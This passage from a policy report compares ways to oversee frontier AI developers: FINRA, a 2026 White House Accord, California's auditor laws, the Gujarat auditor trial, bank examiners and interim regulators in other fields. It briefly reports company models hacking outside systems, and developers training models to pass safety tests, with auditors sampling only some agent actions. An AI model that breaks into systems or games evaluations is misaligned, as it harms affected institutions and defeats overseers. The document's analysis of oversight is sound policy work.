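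FINRA has also let brokers ask arbitrators to erase complaints from the public database. The procedure is meant to remove false or mistaken allegations, but Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob (2021) found in *Deleting Misconduct* that brokers who had succeeded in erasing a complaint were more likely than the average broker to commit new misconduct. FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023 with the SEC's approval.

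Other critics think FINRA is lenient with the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to follow the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year. Kahn reports that SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms on securities lawsuits, so it may benefit from finding bad brokers, but others can check the public records it used.

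It is harder to know whether a government agency would have done better. A 2009 review that FINRA commissioned found that its staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud years before it collapsed. The SEC's own examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997. Federal supervision did not help in that case because the SEC, which supervises FINRA, had also failed to stop the fraud.

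On this evidence, FINRA looks lenient, but investors are probably better off with it than with no regulator of brokers. If this is capture, it is what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture. FINRA also made some of the criticism possible, because the researchers used its public database. Nobody can yet do a similar study of AI developers, because no comparable public record lists each company's incidents.

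### Where the comparison fails

Brokers obey FINRA because a statute requires them to join it to do business, and no such statute covers AI companies. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, pointed out that the international bodies that set standards for banks and for fighting money laundering worked because countries and banks faced real consequences for ignoring them. When compliance is voluntary, he said, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard", according to TechCentral.

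The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. If one of FINRA's members went out of business, FINRA would lose very little of its fee income. If six AI companies paid equal shares and one left, the body would lose a sixth of its budget and all its access to that company's models. During the voluntary stage, a company could threaten to leave whenever it disliked a finding, because it would give up only a badge and not, like a brokerage leaving FINRA, its business.

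FINRA also deals with matters that its staff can discuss in court. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy), a July CFR article, observes that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI tester, by contrast, might discover that a model can break into the software that runs most of the world's power stations. Publishing the details would help attackers, but keeping them secret would leave the power companies exposed. A body with early access to every leading company's models would also be one of the most attractive targets for foreign spies.

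Financial regulators could also rely on established measurement methods. Elham Tabassi, one of the three and a former chief AI adviser at NIST, said on the Lawfare podcast that an AI body would have to "build the ruler and use it both at the same time". She contrasted this with medicine, where randomised trials gave regulators a reliable way to test a drug. She also warned that once models must pass a test before release, developers will train them to pass it, which is easier than making them safe. Developers could run a published test privately and submit a model only when they knew the result. The public may also assume that any model that passes is safe.

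A new standards body would leave the government's existing powers in place. TechCentral notes that under Hassabis's plan, officials would have tested Fable 5 against a published procedure and had later flaws repaired through an orderly process. But Commerce could still have imposed export controls. The plan would make sudden restrictions less likely only if the administration promised to work through the body, and the next administration could break that promise.

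The body would also have limited reach abroad. A Chinese developer that wanted American customers would eventually have to pass the tests, but one that published its model's parameters could not recall them afterwards. Kahn adds that a government could build a dangerous model for its own military and never offer it for sale in the United States. Countries that use frontier models without making them would have no vote on which ones they could buy. TechCentral, a South African publication, makes this complaint on behalf of African governments, which would have no seat on the board.

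### Five design questions

The CFR article accepts that a body like FINRA could work. Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, Tabassi and Duffy argue that five questions about its design are still open:

- Independence. Can companies pay for the body without shaping its conclusions? Before the financial crisis of 2008, the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many ratings proved far too generous. A majority of public members is some protection, but public members can come to share the industry's interests.
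- National security. How can the body use secret information, and handle dangerous findings, without turning into a branch of the intelligence services?
- Legitimacy. Why should Europeans, Koreans or Japanese accept the judgement of an American body paid for by American companies? The American public may also distrust a body that tests for cyberattacks but ignores jobs and privacy.
- Access and talent. Will the body have a guaranteed right to see models, and can it find people able to test them when the companies have hired so many?
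- Measurement. What can a test result prove about a system that changes after the test?

The article first proposes separating three jobs and the funding for each. Money for writing the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, should come entirely from outside the industry. AI companies would pay for shared infrastructure, such as testing software for all evaluators, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. The article suggests pairing the RAND Corporation, which has long experience of classified research, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

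Under this plan, a company could pay for the laboratory without choosing the pass mark, and evaluators could not lower the mark to please a company. The weak point is funding for the specifications. Congress has not provided any, so in the interim it would probably come from charitable donors, who also have their own views on AI. The plan is also less clear about who would pay the evaluators, whose work is likely to cost more than writing the standards.

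Each company would sign one agreement promising several years of both funding and access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so it could not quietly stop one while continuing the other. This improves on Hassabis's plan, which asks for a model shortly before release. But the agreement would still be a contract, and a company determined to break it might choose to pay the damages.

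For secret information, the article proposes that a small group of intelligence officials with security clearances help evaluators design better tests without writing the tests themselves. Findings would come in three versions: a public rating, a confidential report for the company and a classified account of any dangerous ability. The article recommends settling these categories before the first alarming result, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a limit.

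Under the proposal, the body would certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one model on one day soon loses its meaning. It would also state plainly that its early results are provisional. The proposal calls for careers and scholarships for evaluators, along with conflict-of-interest rules, so that the work is more than a stepping stone to a job at an AI company. Allied governments and public interest groups would have reserved seats.

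On the podcast, Nguyen made a smaller suggestion that needs no new institution. Current federal reviews cover only hacking, so he proposed a rapid response team of evaluators and academics who could independently check a claim that a model poses a biological danger and explain it to the public.

### Four steps and two handovers

Separating the jobs protects each from the others, but one organisation then has to pass its work to the next. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters.

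A monitor deals with a danger only if it gets access to the model, detects the danger, discloses it to someone who can act, and gets a response. Each number below is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did, so multiplying them gives the chance that all four succeed.

| Arrangement | Access | Detection | Disclosure | Response | All four succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
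| Expert-led | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Hybrid taking the best of each | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| The same hybrid, with two handovers that each work 70% of the time | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.23 |

In this example, officials are good at getting access and making companies respond, while experts are good at finding dangers and speaking up about them. Combining the two more than doubles the chance of success the government would have alone. But officials have to pass the model and its records to the experts, and the experts have to pass their findings back. If each handover works 70 per cent of the time, both work only 49 per cent of the time, and nearly all the advantage disappears.

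The hybrid beats the government-led body only if each handover works more than about 68 per cent of the time. If hiring good scientists, as Britain did, raised the government's detection rate from 0.5 to 0.8, its overall chance would rise to 0.35 with no handovers between organisations. The hybrid's handovers would then need to work about 87 per cent of the time. A ministry also has handovers between its scientists and its minister, which the calculation leaves out.

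An industry-funded body might get access as often as the government and detect dangers as well as the experts, but its dependence on company money could make it slower to disclose them. With a disclosure rate of 0.5 and a voluntary response rate of 0.4, it would succeed 14 per cent of the time. Making the tests a condition of release could raise the response rate to 0.8 and the success rate to 29 per cent. This gain is a reason to ask for a date for Hassabis's fourth step before setting up the first three.

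Real handovers can fail in very ordinary ways, as when OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach took days to reach Australia's cyber security centre.

Better handover procedures cost little compared with testing. The experts and officials can agree in advance who receives an urgent finding, at any hour, and how soon that person must reply. Both sides need enough people with security clearances to discuss the finding, and they can rehearse with a made-up case. If these steps raised the reliability of each handover from 70 to 90 per cent, the hybrid's chance of success would rise from 0.23 to 0.37 with no improvement in the tests.

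## Auditors hired by companies or licensed by states

The White House settled for a one-page agreement instead of setting up the supervised standards body. Under it, each company promises to control its own models and to hire an outsider to check the controls. Trump signed the agreement, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and the president of OpenAI, Greg Brockman.

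### What the companies promised

The Accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, "during training and deployment". It pays particular attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats, and ensures that its models do not break into other systems.
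2. An internal team. Employees check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. An outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure the company deals with the problems.

The Accord covers training, unlike the plans that OpenAI and Hassabis published in the summer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the Accord's wording on hacking to the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

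The external auditor checks a company's controls rather than its model. If a company means its software to review one in every hundred actions its agents take, and the software does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it is operating as intended, even if an agent could do great damage in the other ninety-nine. The public would want to know whether one in a hundred is enough, but the Accord leaves that decision to the company. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may settle on a higher figure, but they will be setting it for themselves.

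Each company chooses its own auditor. The Accord contains no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and gives the government no role in approving auditors, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The auditor's report goes to the board committee. Nobody has to publish it, so the public may have to rely on a company's own claim that it passed.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. A company that breaks its promises could still violate older laws, including the FTC's rules on deceptive claims. A false statement to investors could be securities fraud, which matters for Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent because they are publicly traded.

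The board committee also creates a legal risk for the directors. In 2019 the Supreme Court of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors who ignore an auditor's warning about an AI model could face a similar claim. These cases are hard to win, though, and any damages go to the company instead of the people its product harmed.

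### The December timetable

The signatories agreed dates with the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December, in a White House statement that CNA (2026) summarised.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the internal controls in place |
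| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

Under this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will check. The auditor may have only a few weeks of work to show the board committee. A January review can therefore establish whether a company has a team, an auditor and a set of standards, but probably not whether its controls work.

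In January, outsiders will be able to see which companies have named an auditor. To judge the auditor, they would also need to know the fee, how long the contract lasts, what access it provides and on what grounds the company can end it. The Accord's wording allows these terms to vary widely. Anthropic might name METR, whose evaluators already work inside the company, while another signatory might hire a consulting firm for two weeks to read its policies.

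### The argument over self-policing

Trump told reporters after the signing, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). He argued that the United States was leading China in AI and should not stifle the technology. Vice President JD Vance also presented cooperation with the companies as better than regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

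A better argument for self-policing than national rivalry is that companies know more about their models than any regulator does, and a rule that prescribes a particular safeguard may be out of date within a year. National Law Review suggests that a requirement to have effective controls, and to let outsiders test them, could last longer. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that companies also need room to innovate in safety. Six competitors also signed the Accord while Congress was still debating which committee should handle AI.

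Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" when nobody had made sure that the companies' intentions matched the public's interest. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. In his view, developers' unsafe decisions harm other people. A company earns money from an early release, but a hospital bears much of the damage if the model disrupts its computers.

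The critics can also point out that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps, or had promised them before, and that those measures had not prevented the summer's incidents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, another internal team would have made little difference, though one that could go directly to independent directors might have helped. The fourth layer therefore addresses a real weakness, provided the directors are willing to delay a product.

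Even some signatories do not treat the Accord as sufficient. Basu reported that Amodei called it only "a start", and the signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The companies' technical knowledge is a good reason to let them design their own controls, but it seems a poor reason to let them choose, pay and replace the person who checks those controls. Research on another industry shows the risks of that arrangement.

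### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat already required plants with a high potential to pollute to commission a yearly environmental audit and send the report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

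The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years, 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed 233 of the plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
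- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated some of the readings. Auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that about 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the engineers' measurements showed that about 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors made up passing numbers instead of taking measurements.

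Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so their honesty evidently depended on who had hired them and whether anyone would check.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across pollutants. That is a modest fall for the typical plant, but most of it came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors.

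The trial supports changing how AI companies hire auditors, but it leaves several things uncertain:

- The researchers tested a package. They cannot say how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements, or the reverse.
- Particulates have a unit and a legal limit, which many of the dangers from AI lack, so two honest AI auditors may disagree where two honest pollution auditors would not.
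- Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditing firms. Only six companies have signed the Accord, and few organisations are able to assess them.
- The reports went to a regulator that could punish a plant or even close it. Without such a regulator, a more truthful report might not have reduced pollution at all.
- The auditors were commercial firms with a very poor record. Non-profits that refuse payment from developers probably have less room to improve.

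One part of the method, rechecking test results, may be easier to apply to AI. A chimney's emissions change from day to day, but an evaluator can run the same test on the same version of a model as often as the developer allows. A second evaluator could therefore catch an invented test result quite reliably. Checking the first evaluator's judgement about a company's internal procedures would take far more work.

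### California's two laws

Auditors in Gujarat already needed the regulator's recognition before the trial began, so official approval had not made them honest. California is now setting up two forms of approval for AI auditors, under laws that took their final form on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register, and SB 813 creates a voluntary mark of expertise for "independent verification organisations".

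| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Register opens, and becomes compulsory, on 1 January 2029 | State publishes its criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| Who needs approval | Anyone who sells or conducts an audit needed to comply with state law | Nobody, unless they want the designation |
| Who pays the auditor | The company under audit | The company may pay market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result |
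| Who receives the findings | The company under audit | No rule |
| Penalty for bad work | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Suspension or loss of the designation |

The enacted text of AB 1405, available on CalMatters' page *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to be independent of the companies they audit. An auditor cannot have a financial or business relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgement, although an ordinary fee does not count. It cannot assess a system or procedure that it helped to design or run for the company. It also cannot assign anyone to the audit who worked on the subject of the audit as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months.

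An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from joining a company for a year after auditing it. The final law bans job negotiations only during the audit, so an auditor can sign a favourable report and ask the company for a job soon afterwards. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own standards instead of the law's independence rules, and their existing licensing board investigates complaints against them. Large accounting firms will probably find it easier to enter the market than small groups of AI researchers.

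An audit report must describe anything the auditor could not assess and any important gap in its access, such as a company's refusal to hand over logs from a training run. This rule is useful, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company. The state publishes information about the auditors and keeps complaints about them, but it does not routinely collect their findings.

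The March 2025 version of SB 813 offered developers immunity from civil claims if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified their model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This would have given developers equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. A later version would have created a state commission to write safety standards, according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators dropped both the immunity and the commission.

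Under the final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency writes the criteria after consulting working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency will consider applicants' technical skill, methods and independence from the companies they assess. Designated organisations report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but do not have to report what they found at any particular developer.

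No developer has to use a designated organisation. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can treat the fact that a proper audit took place as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A careful company may therefore want an audit to show a jury, but a company that expects a bad result has a reason to avoid one, because the injured person's lawyers could ask for the report. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, presented it as a response to federal inaction, and his office describes the system as voluntary and flexible.

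Neither law will affect the auditors that companies hire under the Accord this December. The state does not have to publish its SB 813 criteria for another year, and the register is two years away.

### What a licence is worth to an auditor

A licence gives auditors more to lose than a single client. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients of equal value and finds a serious fault at one of them. If it reports the fault, it has a probability *q* of losing that client. If it hides the fault, it has a probability *p* of being caught and losing its licence and all *n* clients. An auditor that cares only about money is better off reporting the fault when *p* is greater than *q*/*n*.

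If an honest report has a 50 per cent chance of losing the auditor a client, an auditor with six clients is better off reporting honestly once the chance that a dishonest report is discovered exceeds about 8 per cent. For an auditor with only one client, the threshold is 50 per cent. A licence therefore works best on auditors with many clients, and much less well on one that depends on a single large developer. Because there are so few frontier developers, some specialist auditors may well be in that position.

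An unlicensed auditor caught being lenient might lose its good reputation, but a company looking for an easy audit may not mind. If auditors need a licence, a regulator can revoke it even when the auditor's clients are happy.

The chance of discovering a faulty audit in California may be low. Engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' tests, but California has no duty to repeat any. The state can investigate complaints, which are most likely to come from an auditor's employees, since outsiders can't spot mistakes in a report they haven't seen. AB 1405 helps by protecting those who report violations of its rules and by requiring auditors to keep their evidence for ten years.

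The state agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year running the scheme in a 2025 version of AB 1405, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). At the top of that range, California would spend as much supervising AI auditors as the federal government gives CAISI to test models.

The formula also depends on clients needing a licensed auditor. California's register covers audits needed to comply with state law, but SB 53, the state's main frontier AI law, does not require developers to commission an audit. Removal from the register would do very little harm to an auditor that had no legally required audits to lose.

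Illinois's SB 315 creates the demand for audits that California lacks by requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. Developers will no longer be able to avoid an unwelcome report by not ordering an audit, and regular work should attract more people to the profession. But Gujarat's annual audits were compulsory too, and requiring audits while letting companies choose their auditors can create a market for firms that promise easy ones.

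The two states' systems may not fit together well either. Under AB 1405, auditors list the California laws they work under, so an auditor removed from California's register could probably keep auditing under the Illinois law unless Illinois decided to check the register. However, SB 813 directs California's agency to accept audits done for substantially similar requirements where practicable, which could spare a developer from paying twice for the same work.

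### Resident supervisors, as in banks

In May 2026, two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School proposed putting resident supervisors inside AI companies, on the model of bank examiners. This would replace the company's auditor with a public official.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, assigns teams of examiners to the largest ones year-round. The examiners are federal employees with a legal right to see the bank's records, and the bank cannot dismiss them. Banks pay for the supervision through compulsory fees, but no bank picks its examiner or negotiates the price. When examiners find a weakness, they tell the bank to correct it. If it doesn't, the agency can issue an enforceable order, impose a fine or remove an executive.

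An AI supervisor in the same position could read logs during a training run, talk to any employee and see which warnings managers had rejected. METR's evaluators at Anthropic do some of this by agreement. Resident supervisors would need a statute to have these rights without a company's agreement. Until one passes, CAISI could send staff to any company willing to have them. Teams of six at each of the Accord's six signatories would require 36 people, and at an assumed $300,000 per person, they would cost more than CAISI's whole budget.

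The bank failures of 2023 are an objection. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. In March, customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, admitted in an April review that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's problems as it grew and had not done enough about those they found. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Signature Bank failed two days later, and its federal supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, admitted that staff shortages had delayed some of its work there.

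These failures are strong evidence that access alone does not protect the public. Supervisors could see Silicon Valley Bank's records and documented many of its faults, but they were slow to force a change. A supervisor at an AI company could likewise write a series of correct warnings while the company continued its training run. The bank supervisors' warnings did, however, give investigators a detailed record within weeks of the collapse.

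One remedy is to make the response automatic. Since 1991 American law has required regulators to take specified steps when a bank's capital falls below set levels. This did not help with Silicon Valley Bank, because its losses on bonds barely affected the measure of capital that the rules used, so the bank still counted as healthy until shortly before it failed. AI evaluators have no measure of danger even as good as a capital ratio, so a deadline would be easier to apply than a threshold. If a company did not fix a serious fault within, say, 30 days, the supervisor would have to publish the finding or refer it to someone who could halt the work.

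AI supervisors could also publish more of their findings than bank examiners do. Examiners keep theirs confidential partly because bad news can start a run on a bank, but an AI company has no deposits to withdraw. Reporting that a company's software misses some of its agents' actions might embarrass the company and hurt sales, but is unlikely to destroy it over a weekend. Supervisors could keep secret any details that would help an attacker.

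### From company auditor to public monitor

An auditor under the Accord works for the company. It would become a public monitor if someone else chose it, received its findings and had the power to act on them. The companies could make most of these changes in their contracts, without a new law.

| Matter | Under the Accord | For a public monitor | Needs legislation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | The company picks | An outside body assigns an auditor from an approved list | No |
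| Pay | The company pays | A common fund pays a fee fixed in advance | No |
| Dismissal | No rule | Fixed term, with removal only for a cause that the outside body accepts | No |
| Yardstick | The company's own intentions | A published standard that outsiders helped to write | No |
| Checking | No rule | A second evaluator repeats a random sample of the tests | No |
| Report | Goes to the board committee | Goes to a public official on the same day, with a version for the public | No, but a law would stop companies from opting out |
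| Response | The committee sees to repairs | An authority can order a delay or a halt | Yes |

The Gujarat trial supports changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked all at once. Making only one of these changes might not work. An auditor with secure pay may still be careless if nobody repeats the tests, and repeating them achieves little if the company can then hire a different auditor.

Sending the report to a public official matters just as much, because if only the directors receive a truthful report, they can still go ahead with a release. An official who received it the same day could use existing powers, such as those of the FTC or the Commerce Department, even if those powers are poorly suited to the task.

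Companies may refuse these terms, especially those in the last two rows of the table. The federal government could make the others a condition of its contracts. California could ask for some of them under SB 813, since the state has to write criteria on conflicts of interest and independence by 2028. It could designate only organisations that accept repeat testing and fixed terms, although companies that disliked the rules could still hire an auditor without the designation.

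Random assignment would need some adjustment in such a small field. Before drawing a name, the outside body would have to exclude auditors with commercial ties to the company or its rivals, which would rule out Goodfire for OpenAI, for example. It would also have to decide how often to reassign auditors. If they changed every year, each would spend much of its time learning how a company's systems work and would then carry that company's secrets to a competitor. A term of about three years would reduce both problems, but it would give the auditor and the company longer to grow comfortable with each other.

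## Interim bodies in other fields and the handover to law

An interim monitor eventually has to hand its work to a statutory agency or carry on without one. British doctors and scientists licensed embryo research for six years before a statutory authority took over. In the United States, the rules that scientists drafted for genetic engineering never became a general law. Congress replaced the American accounting profession's own overseer only after Enron collapsed. The European Union set the dates for its AI handover in advance.

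### Britain's Voluntary Licensing Authority

In July 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm outside the body. The government appointed a committee of inquiry in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended a statutory authority to license fertility treatment and embryo research, as White (2008), in *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Bill [HL]*, recounts.

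Parliament was more hostile to embryo research. Most speakers in a House of Lords debate on 31 October 1984 opposed it, and within a week officials at the Medical Research Council (MRC), which funds medical science with public money, were discussing a voluntary licensing scheme. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, a history of genetic testing of embryos, quotes an MRC memo from that week reporting that the minister responsible, Norman Fowler, was worried about pressure for a moratorium and was thought to want voluntary self-regulation urgently. In February 1985, MPs voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned the research. The bill ran out of parliamentary time in June.

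Between those two dates, in March, the MRC and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority. They intended it as an interim measure until the government legislated, according to AIM25's archive record, *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*. Clinics and laboratories submitted research proposals, and members of the authority usually visited them before it decided whether to grant a licence. It allowed research only in the first 14 days after fertilisation, a limit taken from Warnock's report.

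Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament, lists the authority's 13 members. The chair was Dame Mary Donaldson, a former Lord Mayor of London. Eight of the others were doctors or scientists, and the remaining four were a social psychologist, a theologian, a former ombudsman and an actress. No minister chose the members. The authority was therefore expert-led, but the MRC paid the costs from its government grant.

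A clinic broke no law by operating without a licence. Five years after the authority began, a minister confirmed that no legislation controlled experiments on human embryos (Hansard, 1990). Refusing inspection could still hurt a clinic's reputation in a small profession, and probably its chances of an MRC grant.

The authority was not neutral about whether the research should continue. Two of its members, Anne McLaren and Malcolm Macnaughton, were lobbying Parliament against Powell's bill. The MRC assigned a staff member, Keith Gibson, to help the campaign, and Hansard lists a K. I. Gibson of the MRC as the authority's secretary. This does not prove that the lobbying affected a licensing decision, but people who opposed the research had little reason to trust the authority.

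The Spectator (1986), a magazine that opposed embryo experiments, complained that the profession had filled a "legislative vacuum" and called the research "a subject too important to be left to scientific committees". It argued that Parliament could still decide before the research became routine, because 15 of the 25 clinics then offering IVF did no experiments.

Parliament also had trouble holding the authority to account. In January 1990 a peer, Lord Kennet, asked where researchers obtained human eggs, and a minister, Baroness Hooper, told him he could get information on the research from the authority (Hansard, 1990). By July the authority had changed its name to the Interim Licensing Authority. That month Lord Kennet objected to a term in its patient consent forms, and Baroness Hooper replied that the wording was for the authority to decide (Hansard, 1990).

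The government took six years to replace it. It consulted in 1986 and published its plans in November 1987, but in October 1989 a minister was still promising legislation "at the earliest opportunity", according to Hansard (1989). In a free vote in April 1990, MPs chose by 364 to 193 to allow the research under licence rather than ban it. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law on 1 November 1990. It created a statutory authority, and the penalties for breaking its licensing rules include up to ten years in prison, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*.

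Of the four cases, this is the closest match to frontier AI monitoring, because experts started work without a statute while legislators argued, but the differences are large. Inspectors could visit 25 clinics and check compliance with a 14-day limit, whereas AI evaluators have no limit that clear. No clinic stood to lose billions by waiting a few months for a licence. The scientists also faced a realistic threat of a ban, which gave them a strong reason to cooperate with a regulator. Nobody knows how the authority would have coped with a clinic that caused serious harm and refused inspection.

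### Genetic engineering under grant conditions

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would use DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. The letter also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, which he did in October.

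About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. A risky experiment, for example, would require special ventilation and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH committee turned these precautions into detailed guidelines, which the agency issued in June 1976.

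The arrangement was a hybrid in which scientists did most of the drafting, officials adopted the rules, and the NIH could withdraw money from anyone who ignored them. It used this power in 1981 against Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had tried an unapproved genetic treatment on two patients abroad. But the NIH also existed to promote the research it was policing, which drew criticism. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, responded by adding more members of the public to the committee.

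A private company that took no federal money could legally ignore the guidelines. Many companies followed them anyway, and the NIH later set up a voluntary scheme for them to register their work. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, some of which would have extended the rules to everyone, but none passed. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, and legislators lost interest as experiments went ahead without accidents.

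In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, acted without Congress. It halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments and asked a panel of residents to study them. In February 1977 it made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, including private ones. The council could adopt the NIH committee's existing text instead of writing its own safety rules.

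The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979, and they remain a condition of funding. Since 1986, federal agencies have regulated the products of biotechnology under older laws on medicines, pesticides and plant pests.

The feared epidemic never came, but it is unclear from the history whether the precautions prevented it or the danger was always small. The NIH also had influence that no AI monitor has, because it funded much of the research. OpenAI and Google pay for their own training runs, so conditions on federal grants would mainly bind universities, which rarely build frontier models.

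### The accountants' Public Oversight Board

American accountants set up the Public Oversight Board in 1977, when members of Congress were considering statutory regulation of the firms that audit large companies. Representative John Moss introduced a bill for a statutory regulator the next year, but it failed. The board supervised peer reviews, in which accounting firms checked each other's procedures every three years.

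Most of the board's five members came from outside the profession. Its last chairman, Charles Bowsher, had run the federal government's audit office. Yet the board could not demand documents or punish a firm, and the firms' membership dues funded it. In 2000 the SEC asked the board to review whether auditors had broken the rules on independence from their clients, but the accountants' representatives refused to pay for the reviews.

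The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. At about the same time, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, passed a peer review by another large firm, Deloitte & Touche. In January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, proposed a new private overseer without consulting the existing Public Oversight Board. Within days, the board's members voted to dissolve it by the end of March.

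Congress went further than Pitt and in July 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which can inspect audit firms, demand their records and fine or ban them. Compulsory fees, mostly from publicly traded companies, pay for it. The SEC did not declare the PCAOB ready to work until April 2003, about a year after the old board's supervision ended.

Nguyen and colleagues warned in July that a badly designed AI overseer might need rebuilding "after its first crisis of confidence". The Public Oversight Board is a good example of what they feared. It had respected members and a long record, but its money and information came from the firms it oversaw.

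The comparison with AI is weaker because nobody designed the board as a temporary body, and its members could rely on the SEC, which already had legal powers over companies' accounts. It is also impossible to show that a stronger board would have caught Enron, whose managers worked hard to deceive people.

### The European code of practice

The EU passed its law first and then asked experts to work out the details. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, provided for a code of practice explaining how developers of general-purpose models could comply with their duties. The Commission's AI Office began the drafting in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, and appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to chair the working groups.

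| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
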